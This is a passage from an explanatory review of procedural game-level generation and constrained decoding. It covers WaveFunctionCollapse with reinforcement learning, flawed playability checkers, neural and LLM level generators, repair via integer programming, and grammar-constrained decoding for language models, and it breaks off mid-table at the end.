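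Bhaumik and colleagues tried 12 versions, trained five networks for each and generated 100 levels with every network. They counted a level as playable if an automated player could reach all the gold. WFC alone produced no playable levels when its patterns came from one example or from three dissimilar ones, and fewer than 2% were playable when the patterns came from three similar examples. With reinforcement learning alone, which changes a random level tile by tile, 15% were playable, but its levels looked messy. The results of the combined method varied widely between versions. The best version learned from three similar levels and ignored patterns that occurred only once, and most of its levels were playable.

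The worst version also ignored these rare patterns, but it learned from dissimilar levels and trained on partly filled grids, and it ran into the most contradictions. A pattern in the best version had about 5.0 possible neighbours on average, compared with 3.7 for the dissimilar levels, so each choice left more ways to continue. The number of patterns does not explain the difference, since the best version had 177 to choose from and the versions using dissimilar levels without rare patterns had 196. Contradictions are also hard to learn from, because the choice that causes one may come many steps earlier.

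### What the checker rewards

The automated player uses a simplified version of the game. It cannot dig, it ignores enemies, and it tests whether it can reach each piece of gold from the start, regardless of collection order. Only 22.67% of the original, human-made levels pass this test.

The checker is badly incomplete, since it rejects more than three quarters of the levels that players received, which people designed to be completed. It is also unsound, because it accepts some levels that cannot be completed. Suppose two pieces of gold lie at the bottom of separate shafts with solid walls and no ladders. The player can drop into either shaft, so the checker accepts the level, although a player who takes one piece can never get the other. It would also accept a level in which enemies make the gold impossible to collect.

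Because of these errors, a generator that imitated the original levels perfectly would score about 23%. That is a fairer standard for WFC than 100%, though WFC still falls far short of it. The best combined version scores well above 23% because the network has learned to make the minority of levels that need no digging, so its score does not show that its levels are better than the human ones.

Bhaumik and colleagues acknowledge that the network will learn to avoid patterns where the player would have to dig to reach gold. Digging is one of the main things a player does in *Lode Runner*, and training on this reward steadily removes the need for it. Enemies and the order of collecting gold don't affect the reward, so the network isn't trained to handle either of them well. Discarding every level that fails the checker would not help, because the checker itself is faulty. Running it on the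 original levels was an easy way to find valid levels that it rejects. Measuring how often it accepts broken ones would require a collection of levels known to be impossible.

Bhaumik and colleagues also surveyed 18 people, who watched a video of the game and then compared pairs of level images without playing the levels. Each person saw five pairs, for a total of at most 90 comparisons among four generators. Participants found the levels from reinforcement learning alone more repetitive and did not prefer them on any other question. They did not think these levels looked more playable than those from WFC, although far more of the reinforcement learning levels had passed the checker. Only one of the two combined versions in the survey beat WFC on apparent playability, and the scores were close.

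Bhaumik and colleagues suggest that participants may have accepted nearly playable levels or mistaken difficult levels for impossible ones. Another possible explanation is that the checker did not account for digging. Some of the WFC levels it rejected may have been playable with digging, and the participants may have judged those levels correctly.

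## Neural level generators and repair, 2016 to 2026

WaveFunctionCollapse guarantees that every small window of its output also occurs in the example, but a neural network trained on the same levels lacks even this guarantee. Training adjusts the network until its output is statistically similar to the examples, without prioritizing the details that a player depends on.

The nine-cell maze shows how a model can match its examples closely and still fail. Suppose a simple model is trained on the 51 solvable mazes and learns only how often each cell is open. The centre is open in 36 of them, b and e in 29 each, and the other four cells in 35 each. If the model then opens each cell independently at these rates, 71% of its mazes will have a path, compared with 40% from tossing coins. The other 29% are broken even though every cell has exactly the right frequency, because a path depends on combinations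 of cells.

Neural networks can learn which tiles go together, especially neighbouring ones. *Bootstrapping Conditional GANs for Video Game Level Generation* (Torrado, Khalifa and colleagues, 2019) explains why counts and distant relations are harder to learn. A level may need as many keys as doors, in different parts of the map, but the usual networks for images compute each part of the output from a small neighbourhood. Training data is also scarce, since *Super Mario Bros.* has only a few dozen levels.

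Bazzaz and Cooper's tests showed that changing a single tile can also make a solvable level unsolvable, but training that rewards correct tile predictions penalizes a single wrong tile only slightly.

### Levels as strings of tiles

In *Super Mario as a String*, Summerville and Mateas (2016) wrote each level as a string, column by column, with one character per tile. They trained LSTMs, neural networks that read a sequence one item at a time and keep a memory of earlier items, on 39 levels from two *Super Mario* games. The networks predict the next tile, so they can generate a level the way a language model generates text.

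They also drew the player's route into the training levels. An A\* agent ran through each level, and a special character marked the empty tiles it passed through, so the network learned to produce a route along with the level. Two other changes concerned the format. One was to read every second column from top to bottom, called snaking, which brings the two halves of a pipe closer together in the string. The other was to add markers showing how far into the level each column was. Summerville and Mateas generated 4,000 levels with each version and tested whether an agent could complete them:

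| Format of the training levels | Completed, without routes | Completed, with routes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain columns | 67% | 96% |
| Snaking | 39% | 93% |
| Plain columns, distance markers | 51% | 94% |
| Snaking, distance markers | 37% | 97% |

The routes probably helped because they turn passability from a global property into a mostly local one. The network only has to continue the route from the last few columns. Sturgeon's path rule works similarly, but its solver enforces every step, whereas the network may break the route at any point.

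In 2018 researchers began to use generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator turns a list of random numbers into a level and a competing network, the discriminator, tries to tell generated levels from human-made ones. Volz, Schrum and colleagues (2018), in *Evolving Mario Levels in the Latent Space*, trained a GAN on a single *Super Mario* level. They then used an evolutionary algorithm to search for random numbers that produced good levels, and an agent to test the results. Some levels still contained broken pipes, which *A Novel CNet-assisted Evolutionary Level Repairer* (2020) attributes to the network's failure to learn which tiles belong together.

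Torrado and colleagues tried to teach their network how distant parts of a level relate. They added self-attention, which lets a network relate any two parts of a level directly, and supplied the number of objects of each kind as an extra input. They also added generated levels to the training set if the levels passed a playability test and were sufficiently new. In *Video Game Level Repair via Mixed Integer Linear Programming*, Zhang, Fontaine and colleagues (2020) report that 58% of this network's levels for a simplified *Zelda* were playable, compared with 24.3% for an ordinary GAN.

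Language models came next. In *Level Generation Through Large Language Models* (2023), Todd, Earle and colleagues trained GPT-2, a 2019 language model, on up to 438,000 levels of the box-pushing game *Sokoban*. They counted a level as new if it differed from every training level by more than a few characters.

| Training levels | Playable | New |
|---|---|---|
| About 440 | 80% | 0% |
| About 4,400 | 66% | 10% |
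| About 44,000 | 55% | 90% |
| 438,000 | 54% | 97% |

The model with the least training data had the highest playable share because it copied its training examples. A playable share therefore means little without knowing how many of the levels are new. The playable shares are lower bounds, because Todd and colleagues counted a level as unplayable if the solver had not solved it within 150,000 steps. GPT-2's earlier training on web pages did not help, since a copy that started from random weights reached 60%.

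*MarioGPT* (Sudhakaran, González-Duque and colleagues, 2023) is a small version of GPT-2 trained on 37 *Super Mario* levels with routes drawn in. Users can ask for features such as many pipes or no enemies, but the model sometimes adds enemies anyway. The test agent completed 221 of 250 levels (the 88.4% playable share quoted earlier), and only one of the 221 needed a second attempt.

The route that the model drew was usually close to the one the agent took. The two differed in height by an average of 1.15 tiles in the levels that the agent completed, compared with 4.56 in the others. But a drawn route is not evidence that anyone can complete the level, because the drawn routes are only loosely constrained by gravity. This is probably because the program that marked the training levels was less bound by the game's physics than the test agent.

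### What 221 successes in 250 show

If the 250 levels are a random sample of what MarioGPT produces under the same settings, the true share of its levels that are playable is between about 84% and 92%, with 95% confidence. A different mix of prompts or a different agent could give a different share.

Comparisons between studies are much less reliable. Sudhakaran and colleagues also trained an LSTM, and their agent could complete only about 31% of its levels. Summerville and Mateas had reported 93% to 97% for their LSTMs with routes. Both studies used the same game and type of network, but their training procedures and test agents differed, and the two papers do not show how much each difference contributed to the gap.

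Even 250 successes out of 250 would rule out only failure rates above about 1.2%, with 95% confidence, since (1 − 0.012)²⁵⁰ is about 5%. For a sample of n levels with no failures, the limit is about 3/n, so showing that fewer than one level in a million fails would take about three million successes in a row.

The playable share matters less if the developer runs the agent on every level before release and discards those it can't complete. MarioGPT would generate an average of 1.13 drafts per released level, and each released level would come with a recorded run that completes it. The ordinary GAN would generate only about four drafts per released level, though many of its levels would be duplicates.

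Running an agent takes time, so Bazzaz and Cooper (2023), in *Active Learning for Classifying 2D Grid-Based Level Completability*, trained neural networks to predict whether a level can be completed. Half of the levels in their data were completable. When the networks were trained on all the training data, 8.8% to 13.6% of the levels they classed as completable were not, depending on the game, and 12.8% to 19.5% of the levels they rejected were completable. A checker like this is neither sound nor complete, but it can save time as a first filter. Bazzaz and Cooper suggest using an agent to check the levels it accepts.

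### Repair as a flow of water

Discarding a broken level also discards whatever was good about it, so Zhang and colleagues repair it with as few changes as possible. They trained a GAN on 50 human-made levels for the simplified *Zelda*, in which the player has to pick up a key and reach a door. They then wrote the repair task as a mixed-integer linear program, which consists of linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers, and a quantity that a solver minimizes.

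The first set of variables describes the repaired level. Each cell has one variable for each of eight kinds of object: wall, empty space, key, door, player and three kinds of enemy. A variable is 1 if the cell holds that object and 0 otherwise. The eight variables of a cell must add up to 1, so every cell holds exactly one object. Further constraints require one player, one key and one door, put walls around the edge, and keep enemies to less than 60% of the available space.

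The next set of variables makes sure that the player can reach the key and the door. We can picture it as water flowing between neighbouring cells. The player's cell may supply water, and the key and the door each consume one unit. For every cell, the program requires:

```
supply + flow in = demand + flow out
```

No water may flow out of a wall or a door. If w is 1 for a wall and 0 otherwise, and N is the number of cells in the level, the program can express this as flow + N·w ≤ N. This forces the flow out of a wall to zero but lets an open cell send out as much as N, which is more than the level needs. Only the player's cell supplies water, so some of the water that reaches the key must have come from there, through cells that the player can cross. Every solution to the equations therefore contains a path from the player to the key.

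In the nine-cell maze, the start would supply the water and the exit would consume one unit. If d and f are both walls, no water can reach the exit and its equation cannot balance, so the solver has to open one of them. If the solver minimizes the number of cells changed, it opens one cell for each bomb the player would have needed. It opens one cell in 59 of the 77 broken grids, two in 17, and three in the grid that is completely walled in.

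Every route through a maze repaired this way uses all the newly opened cells. If some route avoided one of them, the solver could have left that cell closed and changed less of the maze. Least-change repair therefore produces mazes that only just meet the specification, with at least one bottleneck.

Repairing a level by changing the fewest tiles can also spoil its design. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, an enemy stood in a gap in the outer wall, and the repair that changed the fewest tiles replaced the enemy with a wall. They therefore set a penalty of 10 for deleting an object and 1 for moving it by one cell. Swapping the enemy with a neighbouring wall then has a penalty of 2, so the solver closes the gap and keeps the enemy.

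They generated 1,000 levels with the GAN and repaired them all. For comparison, they repaired levels made by drawing each tile at random, with the same overall mix of tiles as the human levels.

| Levels | Playable | Playable and unique | Average distance from key to door |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAN alone | 24.3% | 12.9% | not given |
| Random tiles, repaired | 100% | 100% | 7.8 |
| GAN, repaired | 100% | 85.1% | 8.6 |
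| Human-made | 100% | not given | 12.5 |

The random levels show that the guarantee comes entirely from the solver, which took an average of 0.13 seconds per GAN level. The GAN supplies the style. Human designers tend to put the key far from the door so that the player has to explore, and the GAN closed less than a fifth of the gap between random and human levels in key-to-door distance. It did better on small details, with the repaired levels matching the two-by-two tile patterns of the human levels more closely than the GAN's own playable levels did.

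Most of the GAN's failed levels had the wrong number of players, keys or doors. In a further experiment, Zhang and colleagues included in training a simplified repair step that corrected only these counts. The resulting network produced 747 unique playable levels out of 1,000, and the average distance from key to door rose to 10.1. Training took 55 hours, and they call the results preliminary.

The guarantee covers only what the equations describe. They limit the number of enemies but do not ensure that the player can survive them. They also treat movement as steps between neighbouring cells, which suits *Zelda* and *Pac-Man*, where a repair took 3.22 seconds on average. For *Super Mario*, Zhang and colleagues suggest using rules of thumb, such as a maximum distance between platforms, but the guarantee would then depend on how accurately those rules describe movement in the game.

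Other repair programs use evolutionary search, which can work with any test that a program can run but may not find a repair. Bhaumik et al. (2025) also keep the number of changes small to preserve the look of the level. Repair can supply training data too. *Practical PCG Through Large Language Models* (2023) describes an experiment that started with 60 handmade rooms for the game *Metavoidal*. The team repeatedly generated rooms with GPT-3, a larger successor to GPT-2, repaired the most promising ones and trained the model on those that were new and playable. Eventually, up to 37% of the rooms it generated were both new and playable.

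### Reviewing the parts in advance

Xu and Verbrugge (2025), in *A Database-Driven Framework for 3D Level Generation with LLMs*, use a language model only before generation begins. The model writes entries for three libraries: one of furniture and enemies, one of room types, and one of objects such as keys and exit buttons. Each entry includes placement rules, such as putting an exit key near a locker. One of the two researchers currently checks and corrects every entry. Ordinary algorithms then use the entries to build multi-floor hospital levels for a survival-horror game, so nobody has to review each level by hand.

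The program places one room at a time, always next to an earlier one, and numbers the rooms in order. If the doors and stairs it adds connect each new room to that earlier room, the player can reach any room by passing only through lower-numbered rooms. So if a key is in a lower-numbered room than the exit it opens, the player can reach the key without using that exit. The same kind of argument applies to *Rogue*'s corridors.

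However, the program treats most of its placement rules, including the one about keys and exits, as penalties to minimise, so it can break one rule to satisfy others. Checking each part separately also does not ensure that the parts fit together. For example, two correct pieces of furniture can block a doorway between them. A two-stage repair step at the end is supposed to make the whole level navigable.

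### Games that compile but cannot be finished

When a language model writes a whole game, the rules may be faulty as well as the levels. *ScriptDoctor* gives the model ten chances to write a working PuzzleScript game. After each failure, the model receives the compiler's error messages and the results of a search for solutions. The prompt also includes games written by people.

| Model | Game compiles | At least one level has a solution | Every level has a solution of more than ten moves |
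|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67% | 40% | 7% |
| o1 | 87% | 67% | 7% |
| o3-mini | 93% | 47% | 20% |

The last column somewhat understates the models' performance, because it counts a level with a ten-move solution as a failure, and many good human-made games have short solutions. The samples are also tiny, at most 20 games per setting. Still, the gap between the first two columns shows that a compiler catches only some failures. In further tests with GPT-4o, adding more example games raised the compile rate to 100%, but the share of games in which every level passed stayed between 0% and 10%.

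Finding a solution does not show that the game works as intended. The most complex games were often solvable despite broken rules, or even because of them. In one game, a wizard could destroy walls, and the search program used this ability to move a second character into position for the final step.

Liu and Tatar (2026), in *Grounding Machine Creativity in Game Design Knowledge Representations*, asked two small open models to write scripts for Unity, a professional game engine. Each script had to implement one of 26 common kinds of player goal, such as guarding or rescuing something, within an existing project. Liu and Tatar tried four prompting methods and generated 20 scripts for each combination of goal, model and method. None of the 4,160 scripts compiled.

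When the models worked directly from a goal description, 37% of the logged errors were references to things that did not exist in the project or the engine. Most of the rest were ordinary mistakes such as faulty syntax and duplicate definitions. Having the models write a structured plan first reduced the invented references, but with the most detailed format, 96% to 99% of attempts hit the two-minute time limit. Some of those scripts might have compiled with more time. Unlike the models in ScriptDoctor, these models also received no error messages to learn from.

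These results are weak evidence about current models. Luo and colleagues cite an Anthropic engineer's report that Claude Fable 5.2 wrote the first version of *Saltline*, a browser-based first-person shooter, from a single prompt in about eight hours, without human feedback. The game company Playco used GPT-6 Astra, connected to a game engine, to build three playable prototypes from one basic version. Current models can write working games, but single successes do not show how often they fail. Luo and colleagues also describe Play2Code, in which one program plays the generated game in a browser and reports what it observes to the model that writes the code.

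### Writing the generator instead of the level

A model can also write a program that generates levels. Beukman, Cleghorn and James (2022), in *Procedural Content Generation using Neuroevolution and Novelty Search*, had already searched for generators instead of levels, but their generators were small neural networks. They evolved the networks using scores for how many of each network's levels were solvable and how much those levels differed. The finished network produced levels about ten times as fast as earlier methods, but it offered no guarantees about its levels, and its workings are hard to inspect.

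In *Procedural Content Metageneration via Program Search and Continual Abstraction Discovery*, Siper, Khalifa and Togelius (2026) use the language model GLM 5.2 to write generators in Python. They test the generators on four tasks from the Procedural Content Generation Benchmark, including *Sokoban* and *Lode Runner*. These tasks can be hard for a search that works on levels directly. Khalifa and colleagues tried random generation and two evolutionary algorithms on the benchmark, and none had a valid *Lode Runner* or *Super Mario* level after 200 rounds. However, a level must be more than completable to count as valid. For example, a *Super Mario* level must also have unbroken pipes and few floating enemies.

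Siper and colleagues start from a program that does almost nothing. In each of 50 rounds, the language model rewrites an earlier program or combines two. The new program generates 30 levels, and its score is the average of three numbers: the share of valid levels, their mean quality and their diversity. In half of the 160 runs, the system also kept a library of useful functions, taken from the best programs, for later programs to use. The library raised the average final score in all eight comparisons. A run cost about $25 and took two and a half hours.

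Many of the collected functions do what human programmers have long done by hand. Of the 80 runs with a library, 28 had functions that correct the number of objects, 24 had functions that ensure there is exactly one player, 20 had a search for reachable cells, and 20 had a function that moves objects the player cannot reach. Half of the runs started with handwritten functions, some for the same purposes, so the model may not have invented all of these independently.

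The score does not make validity a hard constraint, so a program can produce fewer valid levels and still score higher if its diversity rises enough. For the platform game *Dangerous Dave*, the diversity measure considers only the player's route, so it did not penalize the programs that used the library for producing levels that looked alike but had different routes.

Thirty valid levels in a row are compatible with a failure rate of nearly 10%, so the score alone cannot establish that a generator is reliable. But a programmer can read a Python program of a few hundred lines. If its last step moves every unreachable object to a reachable cell, the programmer may be able to prove that this step always works, as one can for *Rogue*'s corridors, or add a final check that rejects any failures. Reading MarioGPT's 96 million weights would not provide such a proof.

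## Constraints on language model output, 2021 to 2026

Nobody can prove much about a language model from its weights, but developers can change the short program that draws its tokens. Constrained decoding changes that program so the model can only write text that fits a specification. *GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to programs that rejected invalid continuations as the model wrote, including one from 2021 that produced database queries. Later tools such as Outlines and XGrammar made it fast enough for general use, and OpenAI offers it to its customers. The most common target is JSON, a text format that puts named values between braces, and a program that reads JSON may fail if one brace is missing.

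For each token, a constrained decoder does the following:

1. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, based on the text so far.
2. A checker decides, for each token, whether the text could still grow into a valid result after that token.
3. The program sets the probability of all other tokens to zero. This is the masking step.
4. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
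5. It draws a token, appends it and starts again. It may stop only when the text is valid as it stands.

Suppose a weather program accepts only `"C"` or `"F"` as the temperature unit, and the model has just written the opening quotation mark. If the model gives `celsius` a probability of 0.6, `C` 0.3 and `F` 0.1, masking removes `celsius` and raises `C` to 0.75 and `F` to 0.25.

A program can fill the nine-cell maze in the same way. It goes through the seven free cells in reading order and tosses a coin for each. Before placing a wall, it treats the cells it has not reached yet as open and looks for a path. If the wall would leave no path, the program leaves the cell open. For example, once a is a wall, c must be open. This test is exact because opening a cell never blocks a path. The program never gets stuck, and it can produce all 51 solvable mazes and no unsolvable ones. WaveFunctionCollapse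 can run into contradictions because it tests only whether neighbouring patterns fit, not whether the whole level can still be completed.

### How text differs from a grid

A solver can fill a grid in any order and undo its choices. An ordinary language model writes from left to right, because each prediction depends on the text before it, and standard constrained decoding keeps every token it samples. The output is still valid, because every beginning the decoder allows has at least one valid ending, but the model may give all those endings a very low probability.

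Unlike a grid, a text has no fixed length. An object such as `{"x": 17}` can always take another digit before the closing brace, so a model can obey the mask at every step and still run out of tokens before the object is complete. Dang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, believe that all the widely used tools can fail in this way. Their own decoder checks whether a valid ending fits in the remaining tokens, so when one token is left, it allows only the brace.

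To make this test fast, they express the specification as a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads one token at a time. They work backwards from the last token to calculate which states can reach an accepting state in exactly the number of steps remaining. This solves the problem for any specification that a finite automaton can express, but not for a language that allows brackets nested to any depth.

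Tokens also do not match the symbols of a grammar, such as numbers, names and brackets, one to one. A token may contain all of `true`, only `tru`, or two symbols, such as `}]`. A vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, and running a parser from scratch on each of them would take seconds at every step, so practical tools prepare large tables in advance, which are easy to get wrong.

### A computer-checked proof and a bug

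Bhat, Dandu and colleagues (2027), in *Machine-Checked Grammar-Constrained Decoding*, a conference paper released in November 2026, report that Park and colleagues tested several published tools. Some let invalid text through, some blocked valid tokens, and some never finished preparing their tables, even for simple grammars. Park and colleagues then designed an alternative, Greatgramma, from standard components. Its lexer groups characters into symbols, and its parser checks whether the sequence fits the grammar.

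In a grammar for sums with parentheses, the model may write `+` after `1`, because `1+2` is a valid sum. It may write `)` only if a parenthesis is open, as in `(1`. Greatgramma sorts such cases in advance into those it can always allow, those it can never allow and those that depend on the open parentheses. Greatgramma then has to test only the last group while the model is writing.

Bhat and colleagues wrote the algorithm in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, and proved that its checker is sound and complete for each token. Soundness means that if the text so far has a valid ending, it still has one after any token the checker allows. Completeness means that the checker allows every token that leaves a valid ending possible. They also proved that the checker lets the model stop exactly when the text is valid.

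While working on the proof, Bhat and colleagues found a bug in the published version. Suppose a symbol can be `a`, `aba`, `ababa` and so on. An automaton with two states recognises it. Reading `a` moves the automaton from the start state to the accepting state, and reading `b` moves it back. To permit empty output, the published algorithm let the model stop whenever the automaton was in its start state. But the automaton is also in that state after `ab`, so the model could stop with the symbol unfinished. They corrected this by adding a separate start state to which the automaton never returns.

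The theorem assumes that every character is also a token, that no symbol is empty, and that neither the lexer nor the parser has a state from which no valid ending is possible. Its most restrictive assumption is that the language has a separator, such as a newline, that ends any symbol and that the parser ignores. Languages in which whitespace carries meaning, such as Python, may not have one. Bhat and colleagues proved that a small JSON-like grammar meets all the assumptions, but anyone who uses another grammar has to prove the same for it.

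The proof takes the lexer and parser as given, so it would not reveal a mistake in the grammar. The maze checker that allowed diagonal steps had the same problem. Soundness means only that a valid ending always exists, and the model may never reach it.

### Why some valid results come up too often

The program that fills the maze in reading order can produce every solvable maze, but not equally often. Compare the maze in which only the left and bottom edges are open with its mirror image, in which only the top and right edges are open:

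| Cell | Left and bottom edges open | Top and right edges open |
|---|---|---|
| a | wall | open |
| b | wall | open |
| c | open, forced | wall |
| m | wall | wall |
| d | wall | open, forced |
| e | open, forced | wall |
| f | open, forced | wall |
| Probability | 1/16 | 1/64 |

The masked program produces the first maze if four coin tosses come out right, a probability of 1/16, and the second if six do, a probability of 1/64. If we tossed coins for whole grids and discarded the broken ones, each maze would have a probability of 1/51. The masked program therefore produces the first maze more than three times as often as this method would, and the second slightly less often. It produces the fully open maze, in which no cell is ever forced, with a probability of 1/128.

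The distortion begins with the first cell, a, which the program opens half the time. A path exists in 35 of the 64 grids where cell a is open, but in only 16 of the 64 where it is a wall. A program that chose evenly among these 51 valid grids would open cell a 69% of the time. The mask blocks a choice only if no valid result can follow, and does not account for how many can.

The same thing happens in real code. In *AdapTrack*, Li, Li and Li (2025) had a model complete a call that computes the rank of a matrix in version 2 of PyTorch, a machine learning library. The model assigned a probability of 57.44% to `matrix_rank`, which that version no longer has, 19.21% to the correct `linalg.matrix_rank`, and 0.20% to `matrix_power`, which exists but does something else. With masking, `matrix_power` became the most likely completion, at 57.70%. The decoder allowed the token `matrix` because some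 valid names begin that way, and blocked `rank` two tokens later. By then the output already contained `matrix_`, and `power` was the most likely ending still allowed.

### Estimating the chance of a valid ending

Generating whole texts and discarding the invalid ones avoids the distortion. The DASH randomizer uses random fill for the same reason. But if only one text in a million is valid, the model must generate a million texts on average to get a valid one.

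A decoder could also correct each token's probability as it goes. In *The Parser Already Knows*, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) derive the correction, which multiplies the probability by the chance that the model, continuing freely after that token, would produce a valid text, and then renormalises. For the first cell of the maze, multiplying one half by 35/64 for an open cell and by 16/64 for a wall, then renormalising, gives 35/51 and 16/51. For a language model, nobody can calculate the chance of a valid text exactly, because it depends on every possible continuation. Most remedies proposed in 2025 and 2026 estimate it.

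AdapTrack adjusts its probabilities using the continuations it has already blocked. In the PyTorch example, once it finds that `matrix_rank` is invalid, it lowers the probability of beginning with `matrix` from 60.46% to 0.55%. It then keeps the text it has written with a probability of about 0.9%, and otherwise goes back and chooses a different beginning. Among the several models tested, the largest relative gains over plain masking were 39% in the accuracy of function calls on real code and 7.84% on HumanEval, a general programming test.

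Dang and colleagues' method generates several drafts in parallel, repeatedly dropping unpromising ones and copying promising ones. To judge the drafts, they train a hidden Markov model, a much simpler model of text, to imitate the language model. A program can calculate exactly how likely the simpler model is to give a draft a valid ending. With this guidance, the method needed far fewer drafts to approach the fair distribution.

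Özgü and colleagues trained a small predictor called SHIM. They had the model generate 1,000 texts without constraints and recorded the lexer and parser states at every token, along with whether the finished text was valid. From these records, SHIM learned which states tend to lead to valid endings. They tested it on 14 grammars for formulas about binary numbers and used KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical, to measure how far each method's output was from the fair distribution.

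| Method | Average divergence | Average time per text |
|---|---|---|
| Masking alone | 0.165 | 2.97 s |
| ASAp, which corrects itself by repeated sampling | 0.351 | 16.62 s |
| SHIM with a small neural network | 0.035 | 3.64 s |
| SHIM with logistic regression | 0.038 | 2.52 s |

Özgü and colleagues stopped ASAp after 100 samples per grammar, so it might have done better with more time. SHIM with logistic regression was closer to the fair distribution than masking on three of four database queries and further away on the fourth. SHIM only reweights tokens that the mask already allows, so a poor estimate can make the text less natural but not invalid.

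The correction can be exact in a diffusion language model, which predicts all the positions of a text together and refines them over several rounds. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) uses the independence of the predictions for different positions within a round. The program can first sample the automaton's state at the middle of the text, then fill the two halves separately, repeating this process within each half. The result has exactly the right distribution for that round's predictions.

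GrammarRL instead retrains the model so that the mask has less to correct. During training, the model generates valid outputs under the mask. It receives one reward when a copy that has not been retrained assigns the output a high probability, and another when that copy can reconstruct the input from the output. On three tasks, including recognising names in news text, this raised scores by an average of 9.8 points compared with choosing the most likely allowed token.

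### Do constraints make answers worse?

*Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) proves that masking cannot lower the probability of a correct answer if the mask allows that answer and the prompt and any reasoning before the answer stay the same. Each renormalisation divides the probabilities of the allowed tokens by a number no greater than 1, so none of them can fall. In the maze, tossing coins without a mask gives each grid a probability of 1/128, and each cell that the mask forces doubles the probability of an allowed grid.

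Masking can provide this guarantee and still seriously distort the model's probabilities. In the PyTorch example, it raised the probability of the correct function only slightly, from 19.21% to 20.12%, but raised that of a wrong function from 0.20% to 57.70%. Sampling from the valid names in proportion to their original probabilities would have picked the correct one at least 45% of the time.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested eleven open models with up to 32 billion parameters. When the prompt and the output format were the same, masking either maintained or improved accuracy. The largest gain, 17.4%, came from constraints that included some knowledge of the answer. In one task, for example, the model had to join the last letters of four words, and the mask allowed only answers of exactly four letters. Constraints on the reasoning were less dependable. Making the models begin with "Let's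 think step by step" usually helped, but reduced one model's score on competition mathematics by 6.6%.

Some researchers attribute the losses that others report mainly to differences in prompts and formats. When a format requires an immediate answer, the model has no room to work it out. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, give the equation 3(2x − 1) = 81 as an example. Limited to a JSON object with a single field, the model answered 27, the value of 2x − 1, instead of the correct answer, 14.

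Their remedy is to let the model write a free draft first, then apply the mask while it copies the draft into the required form. With the draft in its context, the model gives the required braces and field names a high probability, so the mask changes little. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, this raised the accuracy of a model with one billion parameters from 15.2% to 39.0%. Across six models and four sets of problems, average accuracy rose from 32.9% to 43.5%, though the model must generate a second text.

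*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) reports a larger loss. In a test of small models, a strict JSON schema raised the share of outputs with a valid form from 61.5% to 100% but lowered the share of correct answers from 19.7% to 11.0%. Much of that loss was in answers that software could not have used anyway. The share of outputs with a correct answer in a usable object fell from 12.0% to 11.0%.

In Ray's second test, a model turned 200 requests for meetings into calendar entries. All the entries had a valid form with or without the mask, but the share that were correct fell from 91.5% without it to 48.0% with it. Nearly all the errors were wrong durations. In one case, a request for a 30-minute meeting became a valid entry for 180 minutes, which a calendar would accept.

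Masking invalid tokens cannot explain this drop by itself, because a mask that blocked only invalid text would have had almost nothing to block if the model already wrote valid entries without it. The two runs probably differed in some other way. The prompts may not have been identical, or the decoder may have accepted only one of several valid ways to order and space the fields. A developer who adds a schema should therefore check that answers are correct as well as valid. The best current models may be less affected, since the models in all these tests were fairly small and Reddy and colleagues found the largest relative gains from drafting in the smallest models.

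### From syntax to meaning

A program can follow the grammar of its language and still use a variable that does not exist or add a number to a list. A grammar alone cannot prevent such errors during decoding, because whether a name is allowed depends on what the program has defined so far. *ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier system by Mündler and colleagues that blocks type errors in TypeScript, a programming language in which every value has a type, such as number or text.

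The checker has to judge unfinished programs, where an apparent error may turn out to be correct once more code is written. In Nagy and colleagues' example, a checker might reject `1 + myString` as a finished expression because it adds text to a number, but the model may continue it to `1 + myString.length`, which is valid because the length of the text is a number.

ChopChop treats the beginning of a program as a description of the set of programs it could become. The developer supplies a grammar and one or more functions, called pruners, that remove programs with a particular fault from this set. If no programs remain, the decoder rejects the last token. An ASP solver does something similar when it rules out all 32 mazes in which a and c are walls without building any of them.

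Suppose the task is to write a sum of odd numbers with an even total, and the model has written `1+2`. ChopChop blocks `+` as the next token, because it would make the even number 2 one of the numbers. It allows another `2`, because the text could still become `1+221`. A finite description that refers to itself can represent the infinite set of possible sums, and the pruners work on that description.

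Nagy and colleagues used ChopChop to enforce correct types in part of TypeScript, and to make a model write programs equivalent to a given one. In both cases it produced valid programs more often than a decoder that enforced only the grammar. However, no algorithm can decide for every requirement whether an unfinished program can be completed to meet it, even if finished programs are easy to check, so pruners may have to approximate.

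### Writing game mechanics during play

*Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (Li, Rahili and Zhao, 2025) applies these ideas to a roguelike game, *Dungeon Crawl Infinite*, which builds its maps with WaveFunctionCollapse. The player describes a new ability in words, and a language model writes the code for it while the game is running. No programmer reviews the code before the game runs it, so a faulty script could crash the game.

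The model writes in sLua, a restricted version of the scripting language Lua, and can call 55 functions that the game provides. Li, Rahili and Zhao divided the grammar of sLua into small grammars, one for each kind of statement or expression. As the model writes, the decoder builds a tree of parsers from these grammars. When a script reaches `local range: number =`, for instance, the parser for the statement creates a child parser for number expressions. The child allows digits, brackets and any name that can lead to a number, such as a variable defined earlier in the script or a character's health.

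If several kinds of expression could come next, the parser creates a child for each, and the model may write anything that at least one child accepts. The decoder then removes the children that cannot parse what the model wrote. The tree stays small because sLua requires a variable's type before its value, and the type usually determines what kind of expression can follow.

The model generates one segment at a time, and the decoder must detect where each segment ends. A number such as 5 could continue as 57, so the decoder treats the segment as finished only when the model generates a symbol that must follow the number, such as a semicolon. A token such as `({` can also span two segments. The decoder then removes the token, stores the part that completed the first segment, here `(`, and requires the next token to begin with that part. The model can generate `({` again if the next segment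 may start with a brace.

Without constraints, the models in the experiment called functions that the game does not have, used variables they had not defined, and assigned functions to number variables. The parser tree makes all these errors impossible. Invented references like the first two were also common in Liu and Tatar's Unity scripts.

Correct types alone do not prevent crashes or endless loops, and no program can decide in general whether another program will ever stop. Li, Rahili and Zhao avoided this problem by restricting the language and the game's functions:

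| Possible failure | How the design prevents it |
|---|---|
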